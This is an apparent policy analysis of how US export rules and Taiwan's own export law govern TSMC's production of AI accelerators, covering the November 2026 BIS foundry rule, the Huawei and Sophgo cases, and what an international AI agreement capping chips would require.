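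TSMC can accept an approved designer's own statement of whether a chip falls under 3A090.a, but approval does not exempt the designer's accelerators from control. To be approved, a company must apply to BIS and pass a review by its End-User Review Committee. The committee considers factors including the applicant's record on export controls, its ability to prevent misuse and its business relationships, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A June 2025 copy of the list of approved designers, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740*, includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek.

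An "authorised" designer can use the same route before BIS has approved it. The company must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of the mostly allied countries that BIS specifies, and must not have a parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. It must also supply information about itself, and its orders must be reported to BIS every quarter. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, designers were originally due to need an application for approval to count as authorised from April 2026, and the status would last only 180 days from the application. BIS later moved the April date to 31 December 2026 (PolicyRisk, *More Time for Techies*, 2026).

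The remaining ways to rebut the presumption depend on the number of transistors. If TSMC packages the chip itself outside China, Macau and the other D:5 countries, it can confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packaging company on a separate BIS list can give the same confirmation. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the January 2025 rule raises the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

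TSMC can estimate a package's transistor count without seeing the design by multiplying the area of each die by the process's transistors per square mm, then adding up the results. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square mm, or about 98 million per square mm. At that density, a package would reach the 30 billion limit with about 305 square mm of silicon. Newer processes fit more transistors into the same area, so packages reach the limit with less silicon.

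This is close to the kind of measurement an AI agreement would need, because the foundry can make it from facts it already has. The quarterly reports are less helpful. They cover authorised designers, but Nvidia and the other large American designers are classed as approved instead, so the reports contain little about the biggest orders. BIS would have to write a new reporting rule for an agreement that counted accelerators.

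### What changed on 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order.

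The main change for foundries is that fewer designers can use a low transistor count to rebut the presumption. TSMC must now check where a designer is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If either place is in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five newly controlled countries, the designer must be approved or authorised instead. BIS says this will give Washington oversight of companies that "leverage advanced semiconductor production capabilities in third countries", a description that fits a Chinese designer using TSMC.

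| Route out of the presumption | Taiwanese designer with no foreign parent | Designer with a Chinese ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by BIS | Open | Open in principle, if BIS agrees |
| Authorised status | Open, but temporary | Closed |
| TSMC confirms a low transistor count | Open | Closed since 19 November 2026 |
| A listed packaging company confirms it | Open | Closed since 19 November 2026 |

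Taiwanese chip designers have kept more options than designers in some countries friendly to the United States. Holland & Knight point out that a company based in Israel cannot become an authorised designer, so an Israeli designer of advanced chips faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it. But being based in Taiwan does not protect a designer whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

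The November rule also restricts Taiwanese companies that actually design accelerators. TSMC now needs a licence to supply a 3A090.a chip for any designer that is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chip is going, including transfers within a country. TSMC could therefore need a US licence to supply an accelerator to a start-up near its plant in Hsinchu. Since authorised status is temporary, the start-up will eventually need approval from a US committee if it wants TSMC to make its accelerators without a licence for each transaction or group of transactions.

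In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for the most powerful chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. It also created a control on the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

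The rescission removed the general worldwide licence requirement, but BIS kept the worldwide scope of the advanced-computing rule. An accelerator from TSMC therefore remains subject to US law wherever it goes, and BIS can require licences for more countries without first extending its jurisdiction. This would help an AI agreement that tracked every chip sale.

The history of the AI Diffusion Rule also shows how easily Washington can reverse such measures. No other government had a vote on adopting or dropping the rule. BIS made another change alone in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some chip exports to China that had previously faced a presumption of denial. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the November rule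 to the Treasury and the National Security Council. If an AI agreement relied on these rules to cover TSMC, its other parties would want the United States to commit to not changing them alone.

### Two orders

In one hypothetical order, Nvidia asks TSMC to make accelerators for an American cloud company's data centre in Texas. In another, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company orders phone processors made on TSMC's 5 nm process, for delivery to Singapore. Each phone processor has 15 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of 320.

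| Test | Nvidia's accelerators | The subsidiary's phone processors |
|---|---|---|
| Made with listed US technology or equipment? | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | 3A090.a, by Nvidia's own statement | 3A090.a, by presumption |
| Status of the designer | Approved | Neither approved nor authorised |
| Ultimate parent | United States | China |
| Destination | United States | Singapore |
| Licence needed? | No | Yes |

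The accelerators are about 50 times as powerful as the phone processors, yet only the phone processors need a licence. Nvidia would not need a licence for the accelerators however many it ordered.

Whether Nvidia needs a licence could depend on the buyer. If the accelerators went to the cloud company's data centre in Malaysia, the exporter could ship them without a licence by reporting the parties, the quantity and the chips' performance each month. Shipments to a Malaysian-owned data centre would need a licence, as would shipments to one in Japan that planned to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese AI developer. Later sellers are responsible for their own shipments, so TSMC does not have to make all of these checks.

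The Singapore order would have been easier to fill before 19 November. TSMC could have packaged the processors in Taiwan and confirmed that each had fewer than 30 billion transistors. This would have overcome the presumption, and the advanced-computing rule would not have applied. TSMC would still have had to check whether the subsidiary or its parent was on the Entity List. Two of the 16 companies that BIS added to the list in January 2025 were in Singapore, so an address there does not show that a company is unlisted.

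The low count no longer helps, because the designer's parent is Chinese. The processors count as 3A090.a, and the order needs a licence for three reasons: the Chinese parent, the destination and the designer's status. Sending the chips to Japan would remove only the second reason. The subsidiary could apply for approval as a designer, or TSMC could apply for a licence, but BIS can refuse either.

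BIS has accepted burdening many harmless chips to catch disguised accelerators. An unnamed source complained to Nikkei Asia that the rule affects phone processors and chips for self-driving cars, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). The article also cites a report that TSMC held some shipments while it checked customers, which TSMC has not confirmed.

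### Why TSMC obeys

BIS has no police powers in Taiwan, and its rules are not Taiwanese law. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taipei plans to align its own rules with the foreign direct product rule. TSMC was following the American rules long before that, and it follows them because the United States can withhold things that TSMC needs.

The most important way US export rules reach chips made in Taiwan is through equipment. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the machines that TSMC uses to build up, etch and inspect chips. These machines need spare parts, software updates and skilled maintenance for as long as they run. If the supply stopped, TSMC could keep working for a time, but its output would fall as machines broke down, and it could not equip new plants on schedule. Dutch machines would not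 solve the problem, because ASML makes the light source for its extreme ultraviolet machines in San Diego, which gives Washington some influence over that supply as well.

TSMC and its customers also depend on American design software, mainly from Synopsys and Cadence. Engineers use it to lay out a chip's billions of transistors and check that the design will work on a particular TSMC process. Replacing it would mean redoing years of joint work by the software companies, TSMC and its customers.

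Washington can also put pressure on TSMC through those customers. Companies in North America, including Nvidia, Apple and AMD, provide most of TSMC's revenue. They are subject to US law and would have to stop placing orders if Washington prohibited them from dealing with TSMC. An order from the Singapore subsidiary is worth little to TSMC by comparison.

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the United States can punish ordinary violations with civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. At the wafer price assumed earlier, an illegal order for a million accelerators would be worth about $500 million and could bring a fine of about $1 billion. Wilful violations are crimes, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. TSMC's plants in Arizona add to its exposure because American courts have jurisdiction over them.

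BIS can also deny a company access to goods subject to US export law. According to the November rule, foreign companies that take part in evasion could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans, and countries that tolerate it could face import restrictions and tighter controls. Taiwan's government therefore has its own reason to want TSMC to comply.

The heaviest of these penalties, cutting off TSMC's equipment, would be hard to use because it would also cut off the supply of processors to Nvidia, Apple and much of the American AI industry, and neither Intel nor Samsung could quickly replace TSMC. A fine or a refused licence is a more believable threat, and is enough to make TSMC turn away a doubtful customer, since it would lose far less from the missed sale than from a dispute with Washington. These lighter penalties would be less effective at enforcing an AI agreement that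 required deep cuts in accelerator production, because TSMC could lose a large part of its business by complying.

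## How US control of TSMC has worked in practice

When TSMC knows that a US rule covers an order, it obeys quickly. In 2020 it stopped supplying Huawei, its second-largest customer, within four months of a new US rule. But it later made AI processor dies for Huawei, probably millions of them, because another Chinese company had placed the orders. Washington can change what TSMC does within days, but it may take far longer to discover orders like these.

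### Huawei in 2020

The United States put Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC kept supplying it for another year because the direct product rule did not yet cover Huawei's chips. Under a separate test, still in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, US law generally covers a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. TSMC judged that its chips for Huawei were below that level.

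On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the direct product rule to chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs using listed American equipment. TSMC accepted no new orders from Huawei after that day. BIS allowed 120 days for wafers already in production, and TSMC's shipments to Huawei ended in mid-September. BIS amended the rule again in August because Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed.

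Huawei provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but losing this customer did TSMC little harm. Other customers wanted the capacity, and TSMC's revenue in dollars grew by about 31% in 2020. TSMC could not replace lost orders this way if an AI agreement limited every accelerator customer.

The 120 days also gave Huawei time to stockpile chips. During a similar delay in an AI agreement, a plant processing 15,000 wafers a month could make the processors for three million accelerators, at the rates worked out earlier.

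### The dies ordered through Sophgo

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US government. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the die. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo at once, and the US government later blacklisted the company, according to Tweakers' *Reuters: TSMC krijgt mogelijk miljard dollar boete*. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

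There is no official count of the dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that there were more than two million. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated almost three million. A 910B has about a third of an H100's performance, according to Huawei's published figures, so two million working dies would equal roughly 670,000 H100s.

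An outside laboratory exposed the orders after the chips had reached Huawei's products. Neither a licence application nor TSMC's own checks had done so earlier. TSMC knew how many wafers it had made and what was printed on them, but it said it did not know who the real customer was.

This deception would have been harder under an agreement that counted everyone's accelerators. The count would have included the dies no matter who ordered them, so Sophgo would have had to disguise the chips as well as the buyer. Inspectors still could not have learned from the count where the dies went.

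Six months after the discovery, Reuters reported that the United States might fine TSMC $1 billion or more. BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty since. TSMC's liability depends largely on what it had reason to know, because the direct product rules apply when a company has "knowledge" of a restricted customer or destination. BIS's definition of knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. An analyst quoted by Tweakers argued that the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei had been too high.

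Because the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction, a $1 billion fine would imply orders worth at least $500 million. It would also equal about two days of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum, as it did in February 2026, when the American equipment maker Applied Materials settled for about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to SMIC (Mondaq, *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*). Other companies have paid proportionately less, such as the German company Bosch, which agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million of sales to Huawei (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*).

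The Bosch sales ran from 2020 to 2024, and the penalty came in 2026. A fine that comes years later may make companies more careful about future orders, but it does not recover chips that a buyer is already using.

### The halt of November 2026

BIS released its latest foundry rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. By the next day TSMC had told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC's guidance generally limits these customers to 28 and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC confirmed that it would comply with the rule but declined to comment on the details.

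Samsung reportedly suspended some Chinese shipments too, so Chinese designers could not simply move their orders to TSMC's main rival. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC also held some shipments for non-Chinese designers during its checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. TSMC seems to have accepted delays to lawful orders to avoid the risk of filling an unlawful one.

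In early June, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, warned that front companies for Chinese firms could order custom chips from foundries. Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim wrote to BIS about the gap on 8 June, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). BIS closed the gap with a rule more than five months later. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the day the rule took effect, two years after the Sophgo discovery. Reuters could not verify how those orders had qualified.

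TSMC must now check more closely where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, who packages their chips and how the chips are shipped. The checks also cover subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. They would stop an order like Sophgo's, since Sophgo was openly Chinese and would need a licence. They are less likely to stop a front company that hides its owners, because TSMC relies on information from customers and company registers. TSMC also cannot use these checks to track a chip after delivery, as the server-smuggling cases prosecuted in Taiwan suggest.

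BIS could do more of the checking itself. In the Sophgo case, an investigation began only after someone had bought the right processor and cut it open. BIS's regulations allow it to investigate abroad, demand information and verify shipments, although its officials must respect the host government's laws "to the extent possible".

### Why the rules do not cap production

All three cases concerned particular customers. An AI agreement might instead need to limit the number of accelerators for everyone, American companies included, and there BIS has a gap in its powers. Its licences cover three kinds of movement, which BIS defines in sections 734.13, 734.14 and 734.16 of its regulations:

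| Movement | Definition | Accelerators sent directly from Taiwan to Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Shipment out of the United States | No |
| Reexport | Shipment from one foreign country to another | No |
| In-country transfer | Change of end use or end user within one foreign country | No |

A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and BIS guidance defines a foreign country as one "other than the United States". A direct shipment from TSMC to an American data centre is therefore not a reexport, and BIS would not cover it even by extending its licence requirement to every country. Under these definitions, the new "worldwide" licence requirement for chips from unapproved designers also seems to exclude it.

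Some accelerators go from Taiwan to Mexico, where Taiwanese companies assemble many AI servers for American buyers. That shipment is a reexport, so BIS could require a licence for it, but the companies could avoid the requirement by assembling the servers in Taiwan or Texas.

BIS could set a quota for accelerators going to the rest of the world and refuse licences once TSMC had filled it. Only American buyers would then have no limit, which is the opposite of what most other governments would want from an agreement.

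The United States would need other laws to cap purchases by American buyers. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The United States used it for a quota on South Korean steel in 2018 and a 25% tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026. To use it for an AI agreement, the administration would have to find that importing accelerators threatens national security, which would be awkward because American companies design these chips and want to buy them. Import restrictions also wouldn't cover the accelerators TSMC makes in Arizona. Congress would probably have to pass a law on production or ownership to cover both imported and American-made chips.

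The closest thing to a quantity limit in the present rules is a cap on sales to China. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits a seller's shipments of an eligible chip to China and Macau to 50% of its shipments of that chip to American users. If Nvidia sold a million of one model in the United States, it could seek licences to sell up to 500,000 in China and Macau. Because the cap rises with American sales, it protects the American share of supply but doesn't limit the total.

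The same rule does affect how TSMC uses its plants. An exporter cannot get a licence under it if making the chips for China would take foundry capacity away from American customers who want similar or more advanced chips. BIS is therefore already willing to attach conditions to production in Taiwan, and it could in principle attach others.

The US could also use export controls on chipmaking equipment. A machine sent from California to Hsinchu is an ordinary export, so BIS could require a licence and grant it only if TSMC supplied its output figures. In 2025 Washington revoked the standing permission that let American suppliers ship tools freely to TSMC's plant in Nanjing, China. After 31 December each tool, spare part or chemical covered by the change would need its own approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't revokes TSMC's authorization to ship tools to its fabs* (2025). The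 government later granted the plant an annual licence. Similar annual licences for plants in Taiwan could carry a production limit, though refusing one would also hold up phone and car chips.

Counting chips would be easier than capping them, but TSMC has resisted giving Washington customer records before. During the 2021 chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked semiconductor companies for information on stocks, orders and customers. TSMC replied but said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. An AI agreement would need that data and would have to legally require TSMC to provide it.

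### How often Washington changes its mind

Other governments would also have to ask how long a US rule would stay in place. Policy on Nvidia's sales to China changed several times in less than two years:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | BIS tells Nvidia it needs a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier US limits |
| July 2025 | The administration says it will grant the licences |
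| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% |
| January 2026 | BIS drops the presumption of denial for the H200 and its equivalents |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' remote computing and their use of foreign foundries |

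According to BIS, the January rule covers the H200 and its equivalents, along with less advanced chips. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 with more memory, so, like the H100, its performance is more than three times the main 3A090.a threshold. BIS kept the threshold but became more willing to approve sales above it. A treaty that fixed only the text of the rules would not have covered this change, because it came mostly through licensing policy.

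US–China trade talks have also altered the rules that apply to TSMC. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. In November, it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025). The suspension followed trade negotiations with China, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025). It covered part of section 734.9(e), the direct product rule for listed companies, so for that year TSMC no longer had to treat a company as listed merely because a listed company owned at least half of it.

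Other changes came from disagreements or delays inside the administration. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule arrived about 18 months after the decision to drop the rule. BIS (2026) postponed the April deadline for chip designers only four days beforehand.

BIS has also reversed its reading of its own powers. It once advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and it supported a bill in Congress to change that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS issued the control in November without waiting for the bill. A future administration could return to the older reading.

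Some controls have lasted. The limits on Huawei that began in 2020 continued under President Biden and in Trump's second term. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since October 2022, despite interruptions. But an AI agreement needs more than a general tendency to restrict China, because its parties would be giving up computing power on the understanding that a particular limit would still apply next year.

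### Why China would hesitate

China would be relying on BIS, whose main task in this field has been to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies. BIS would decide which designers to approve and which orders to question, and it would see the results first. If a report showed that a Chinese company had lawfully ordered more accelerators under the agreement, BIS could use it to choose its next addition to the Entity List. The Straits Times reports that Beijing has already threatened to retaliate against the November rule.

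The gap for direct shipments would make this worse. Without new American legislation, BIS could hold Chinese buyers to the agreed number of chips but could not stop American buyers from taking as many as TSMC could make. China would have to trust Washington to restrain American companies, and would have no comparable power over TSMC if Washington did not.

Chinese officials would find it hard to endorse US jurisdiction over factories in Taiwan, which they regard as Chinese territory. The direct product rule helps here because it depends on the use of American technology rather than on territory. A treaty could require the United States to control "products made with its technology" without mentioning Taiwan, and Beijing could accept that wording without conceding anything about who governs the island.

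China does not object to extraterritorial controls on principle, since it announced its own in October 2025. Those rules required licenses for some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, metals needed for chipmaking equipment and many other products. China suspended the rules the following month as part of a truce with Washington. If it reinstated them, it could withhold the metals in response to a broken promise about TSMC, though this would hurt many industries unrelated to AI.

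### What a US promise would have to contain

The United States could answer much of this by binding itself. It would promise the other parties to apply its rules to TSMC in an agreed way, and Taiwan would not have to sign anything. To be worth having, the promise would need to cover at least these points:

- The limits apply to American buyers on the same terms as everyone else, including direct shipments from Taiwan and chips made in Arizona. Congress passes the necessary law before the agreement takes effect.
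- The agreement fixes the performance thresholds and also how BIS will treat licence applications. Changing either requires the other parties' consent or a long period of notice.
- BIS collects figures for every accelerator order at TSMC, including Nvidia's, and passes them to the agreement's technical body. It cannot use those figures for unrelated trade controls.
- The text lists the extra restrictions on China that the United States may keep. China would otherwise treat each new one as a breach, while Washington would call it national security.
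- BIS investigates suspected diversion within a set time and reports the result to the other parties. The Sophgo inquiry has no public outcome after more than two years.
- A party that wants to leave gives notice, and production limits continue until the notice runs out.

The fourth point might be the hardest to negotiate. China would gain little by joining if the United States could keep any restriction it liked. But if the United States had to give up all its restrictions, many in Congress would see the agreement as a way for China to get the chips that six years of controls were meant to deny it.

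Congress could weaken the promise later as well. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but American courts will apply a later act of Congress even when it conflicts with the treaty. Presidents have also left arms agreements without a vote, as Trump did in 2019 when he withdrew from the treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles after six months' notice. The other parties to an AI agreement could protest a breach or stop complying, but they could not make BIS issue or refuse a licence.

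A binding promise would still improve on the present position, in which Washington can change the rules without having to explain itself to other governments. It would make any change visible to those governments and give them a recognised reason to respond. This would matter most if the United States also stood to lose something if the agreement collapsed, such as China's limits on its own chipmakers.

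The promise could not exempt TSMC from Taiwanese law. BIS acknowledges that companies following its rules must still obey the laws of the country where they operate. If Taipei forbade TSMC to hand over its customers' records, or refused to let inspectors into a plant in Hsinchu, the United States could threaten the company with penalties but could not change Taiwan's law.

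## Taiwan's own export controls

Taiwan's government has direct power over TSMC that Washington lacks. It can hold a shipment, demand the company's records and prosecute it in a Taiwanese court. So far it has hardly used this power on AI chips. As of November 2026, sending an Nvidia accelerator to China without permission was not a crime under Taiwan's export law, even when it broke American rules. The government plans to close this gap, and some legislators want to go further. Both proposals target smuggling to China, but an AI agreement might also need Taiwan to count and limit the chips that go to American buyers.

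### Permits and lists

The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) and *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) govern Taiwan's export controls. Article 13 of the Act requires a company to get a permit to export any strategic high-tech commodity, whatever the destination. The company must truthfully declare who will use the goods and for what, and it needs permission to change either.

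The ministry decides which goods are on the list. Taiwan bases its list on those of the four groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate controls on weapons-related exports, though it belongs to none of them. It adopted the European Union's lists of military and dual-use goods in 2009, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*. According to 聯合新聞網, the ministry added advanced chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and the technology for developing gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC uses in its 2 nm process, in February 2026.

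Taiwanese firms must get a permit before exporting to any foreign company, institution or individual on a separate entity list. Since 2004, a catch-all rule has also covered goods that are not on the controlled list but might help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles. This rule would not normally cover goods for a data centre that trains commercial AI models.

To get a permit, the exporter submits the transaction papers and an end-use assurance from the importing government, the importer or the final user. The permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. Exporters must keep their records for five years, and officials can demand them, including records of where the goods ended up. Customs officers can detain certain goods that pass through Taiwan's ports without permission on their way to a restricted area.

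"Restricted area" is the term that decides how severe the punishment is:

| Violation | Maximum or range of penalties |
|---|---|
| Sending listed goods to a restricted area without a permit | Five years in prison and a fine of NT$3 million; the trade office must also suspend the firm's trading for 1–12 months or cancel its registration |
| Sending listed goods anywhere else without a permit | A fine of NT$60,000–3 million, suspension for 1–12 months, or loss of registration |
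| Refusing to hand over documents or allow an inspection | A warning, a fine of NT$60,000–3 million, or suspension for 1–12 months |

A penalty of NT$3 million, roughly US$100,000, would barely affect TSMC. Suspension would be much heavier, because at its third-quarter revenue TSMC takes in about $15.6 billion a month, nearly all of it from customers abroad. The Act lets a suspended firm complete earlier deals if the trade office verifies them. Even with this exception, Taipei would hesitate to suspend its most important company, much as Washington would hesitate to cut off TSMC's supply of equipment.

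Taiwan treats China as a restricted area for only 12 kinds of wafer-making equipment, and not for chips or the key materials for making them. The legislator Chung Chia-pin told parliament in July 2026 that other restricted areas are subject to a list of more than 10,000 items, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency. The general list also has no equivalent of 3A090, the American category for powerful AI chips, as the law professor Lin Ching-fu pointed out at a parliamentary hearing in November, according to 聯合新聞網.

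### Huawei and SMIC

On 10 June 2025 Taiwan added 601 names to the entity list, including Huawei, SMIC, several of their subsidiaries, and organisations in Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Myanmar. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) gives the new total as 10,844. The ministry said it had mainly followed the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, and cited national security and the spread of weapons as its reasons.

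The listing required Taiwanese companies to get a permit from the trade office before selling to Huawei or SMIC, but it did not ban those sales. It also did not change China's status as a restricted area, so a firm that sold chips to Huawei without a permit would seem to risk an administrative fine and suspension rather than prison.

Companies expected Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC to have little effect because both had been on the American Entity List for years. It could matter more to smaller Taiwanese firms that sell materials, parts or construction services to Chinese chip plants, since some of their goods contain too little American technology to fall under US rules.

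Beijing condemned the listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. In July 2025 China banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese entities, most connected with defence. It cited their military role and support for Taiwanese independence, so the ban may have had little to do with Huawei.

Taipei has kept adding names, and by November 2026 the list had more than 11,660. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation* reports that one update also removed seven names. A Taiwanese researcher has argued for filling gaps by reviewing organisations that the United States listed before 2022, without automatically adopting every American listing (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026)).

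An entity list works only if the exporter knows who the real buyer is, so listing Huawei earlier would probably not have stopped the orders placed through Sophgo.

### The servers at Keelung

On 20 May 2026 coast guard officers in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, uncovered a suspected scheme to smuggle AI servers to China. The American company Supermicro had made the servers, which contained Nvidia's B300 accelerators. In August prosecutors indicted nine people over 74 of the servers, though Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS reported eight defendants.

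Nvidia's standard B300 server holds eight accelerators, each more than twice as powerful as an H100. If the 74 servers were standard, they contained 592 accelerators, with the power of at least 1,200 H100s. A single server would have exceeded MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored sites.

The prosecutors charged the defendants with breach of trust and forgery because no export offence applied. Both charges depend on deception, and breach of trust also requires acting against the interests of someone whose affairs one is handling. A company that sent the same servers to an unlisted Chinese buyer, with honest paperwork and its owners' approval, would probably have committed no crime in Taiwan. *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that officials warned exporters that such sales might break American rules. A Taiwanese court, however, could punish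 such sales only under other local laws.

### The ministry's plan and the lawmakers' bill

The government had known about the gap for some time but was reluctant to act. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported in June that leaders in Taipei were uncomfortable about restricting the industry behind Taiwan's stock market boom. In October the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, announced a plan to put AI servers and cutting-edge chips on the controlled list. He told Bloomberg, in an interview carried in The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, that unauthorised shipments to China would then be a crime. He linked the plan to Taiwan's new trade agreement with the United States and declined to say when it would start.

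The ministry can list AI servers and chips by public notice under Article 13, without a vote in parliament. But prison sentences apply only to exports to restricted areas, and China counts as one only for 12 kinds of equipment. For prison sentences to apply, the ministry would also have to extend that status to cover AI servers and chips.

Legislators from the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), led by Chung, have proposed a separate bill. It would write the ban on unlicensed chip exports to China into the Act itself and double the maximum prison sentence. It would also cover indirect routes, so a seller who sent chips to China through Malaysia would face the same penalties.

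| | Ministry's plan | DPP legislators' bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal step | New notice under Article 13 | New Articles 13-2 and 27-3 |
| Who must approve | Ministry | Parliament |
| Goods | AI servers and advanced chips first, machine tools later | Specified chips, and key materials, parts and equipment for making them |
| Main destination | China, North Korea, Iran and Russia | China, including through third countries |
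| Maximum prison sentence | Five years | Ten years |
| Fine | Up to NT$3 million | NT$5–10 million |
| Status in late November 2026 | In preparation, no start date | Before parliament |

Lin told the hearing on 2 November that the fines should rise with the value of the goods. His example was the Supermicro affair, in which a supposed South-East Asian buyer had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. The present maximum fine is about 0.004% of that sum, and the bill would raise it to only about 0.013%. The bill's mandatory confiscation of illegal gains would be a greater deterrent. Lin also noted that the bill leaves out software and technology, and he would rather amend Article 13 than create a parallel rule.

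Several lawyers at the hearing preferred the ministry's route because officials can update a notice quickly. They also wanted the law to distinguish companies that knowingly break it from those deceived by a customer. TSMC has an interest in that distinction after the Sophgo affair. 聯合新聞網 reported that three TSMC representatives attended the hearing and did not speak.

The ministry does not oppose the bill but seems to prefer its own plan. In its written report to the hearing, it promised to align Taiwan's rules with American ones, including the foreign direct product rule, and to extend controls to technology sent electronically (聯合新聞網). On 17 November, after BIS announced its new foundry rule, the ministry said it would keep discussing controls with Washington. In the meantime, the American customers placing the orders would apply for any US licence, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級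 經濟部說話了* (2026).

The opposition could stop the bill, because the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with Beijing, and the smaller Taiwan People's Party together have a majority in parliament. Neither party appears to have taken a formal position on the bill. They could not vote down the ministry's notice in the same way, but they could amend the Act to narrow the ministry's powers.

### Two days of pressure on South Africa

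Taiwan has also tried to use chip exports in a diplomatic dispute. South Africa, which broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1998, had been pressing Taipei to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the administrative capital. On 23 September 2025, Taiwan's trade office announced that 47 products, including chips, would need approval before export to South Africa. It said South Africa's actions had harmed Taiwan's national and public security.

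Taipei suspended the measure two days later, before it took effect, because South Africa had asked for talks. The threat may have helped bring about the talks. It did Taiwan little harm, since South Africa buys very few Taiwanese chips.

The episode shows that Taipei can announce or drop a control on a particular country within days, and that it sees chip permits as a way to defend its international standing. If Taipei issued the permits under an AI agreement, a government in dispute with it might fear losing its supply of accelerators. The other parties would therefore want Taipei to promise to refuse permits only on grounds set out in the agreement.

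### Permits for every destination

Article 13 could apply to the direct shipments from Taiwan to the United States that American export rules do not cover. Taiwanese law treats these as ordinary exports, so once the ministry had listed accelerators, it could require a permit for exports to American buyers as well as to everyone else.

The present regulations would let many of these shipments through without a permit. Exporters with an approved internal compliance programme don't need one to send listed goods to the United States or Japan if the buyer is not on the entity list. To implement an AI agreement, the ministry would have to end this exemption for accelerators, which it could do by amending its own regulations.

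| Accelerators from Taiwan to | Now | Once on the controlled list | For an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted company in China | Generally no permit | Permit, with prison for violations if China's restricted status covers chips | Permit within an agreed limit |
| A data centre in Malaysia | Generally no permit | Permit, with fines for violations | Permit within an agreed limit |
| A data centre in Texas | Generally no permit | Permit, unless the exporter qualifies for the exemption | Exemption removed, same limit rules |
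| A data centre in Taiwan | No permit | No permit | New law needed |

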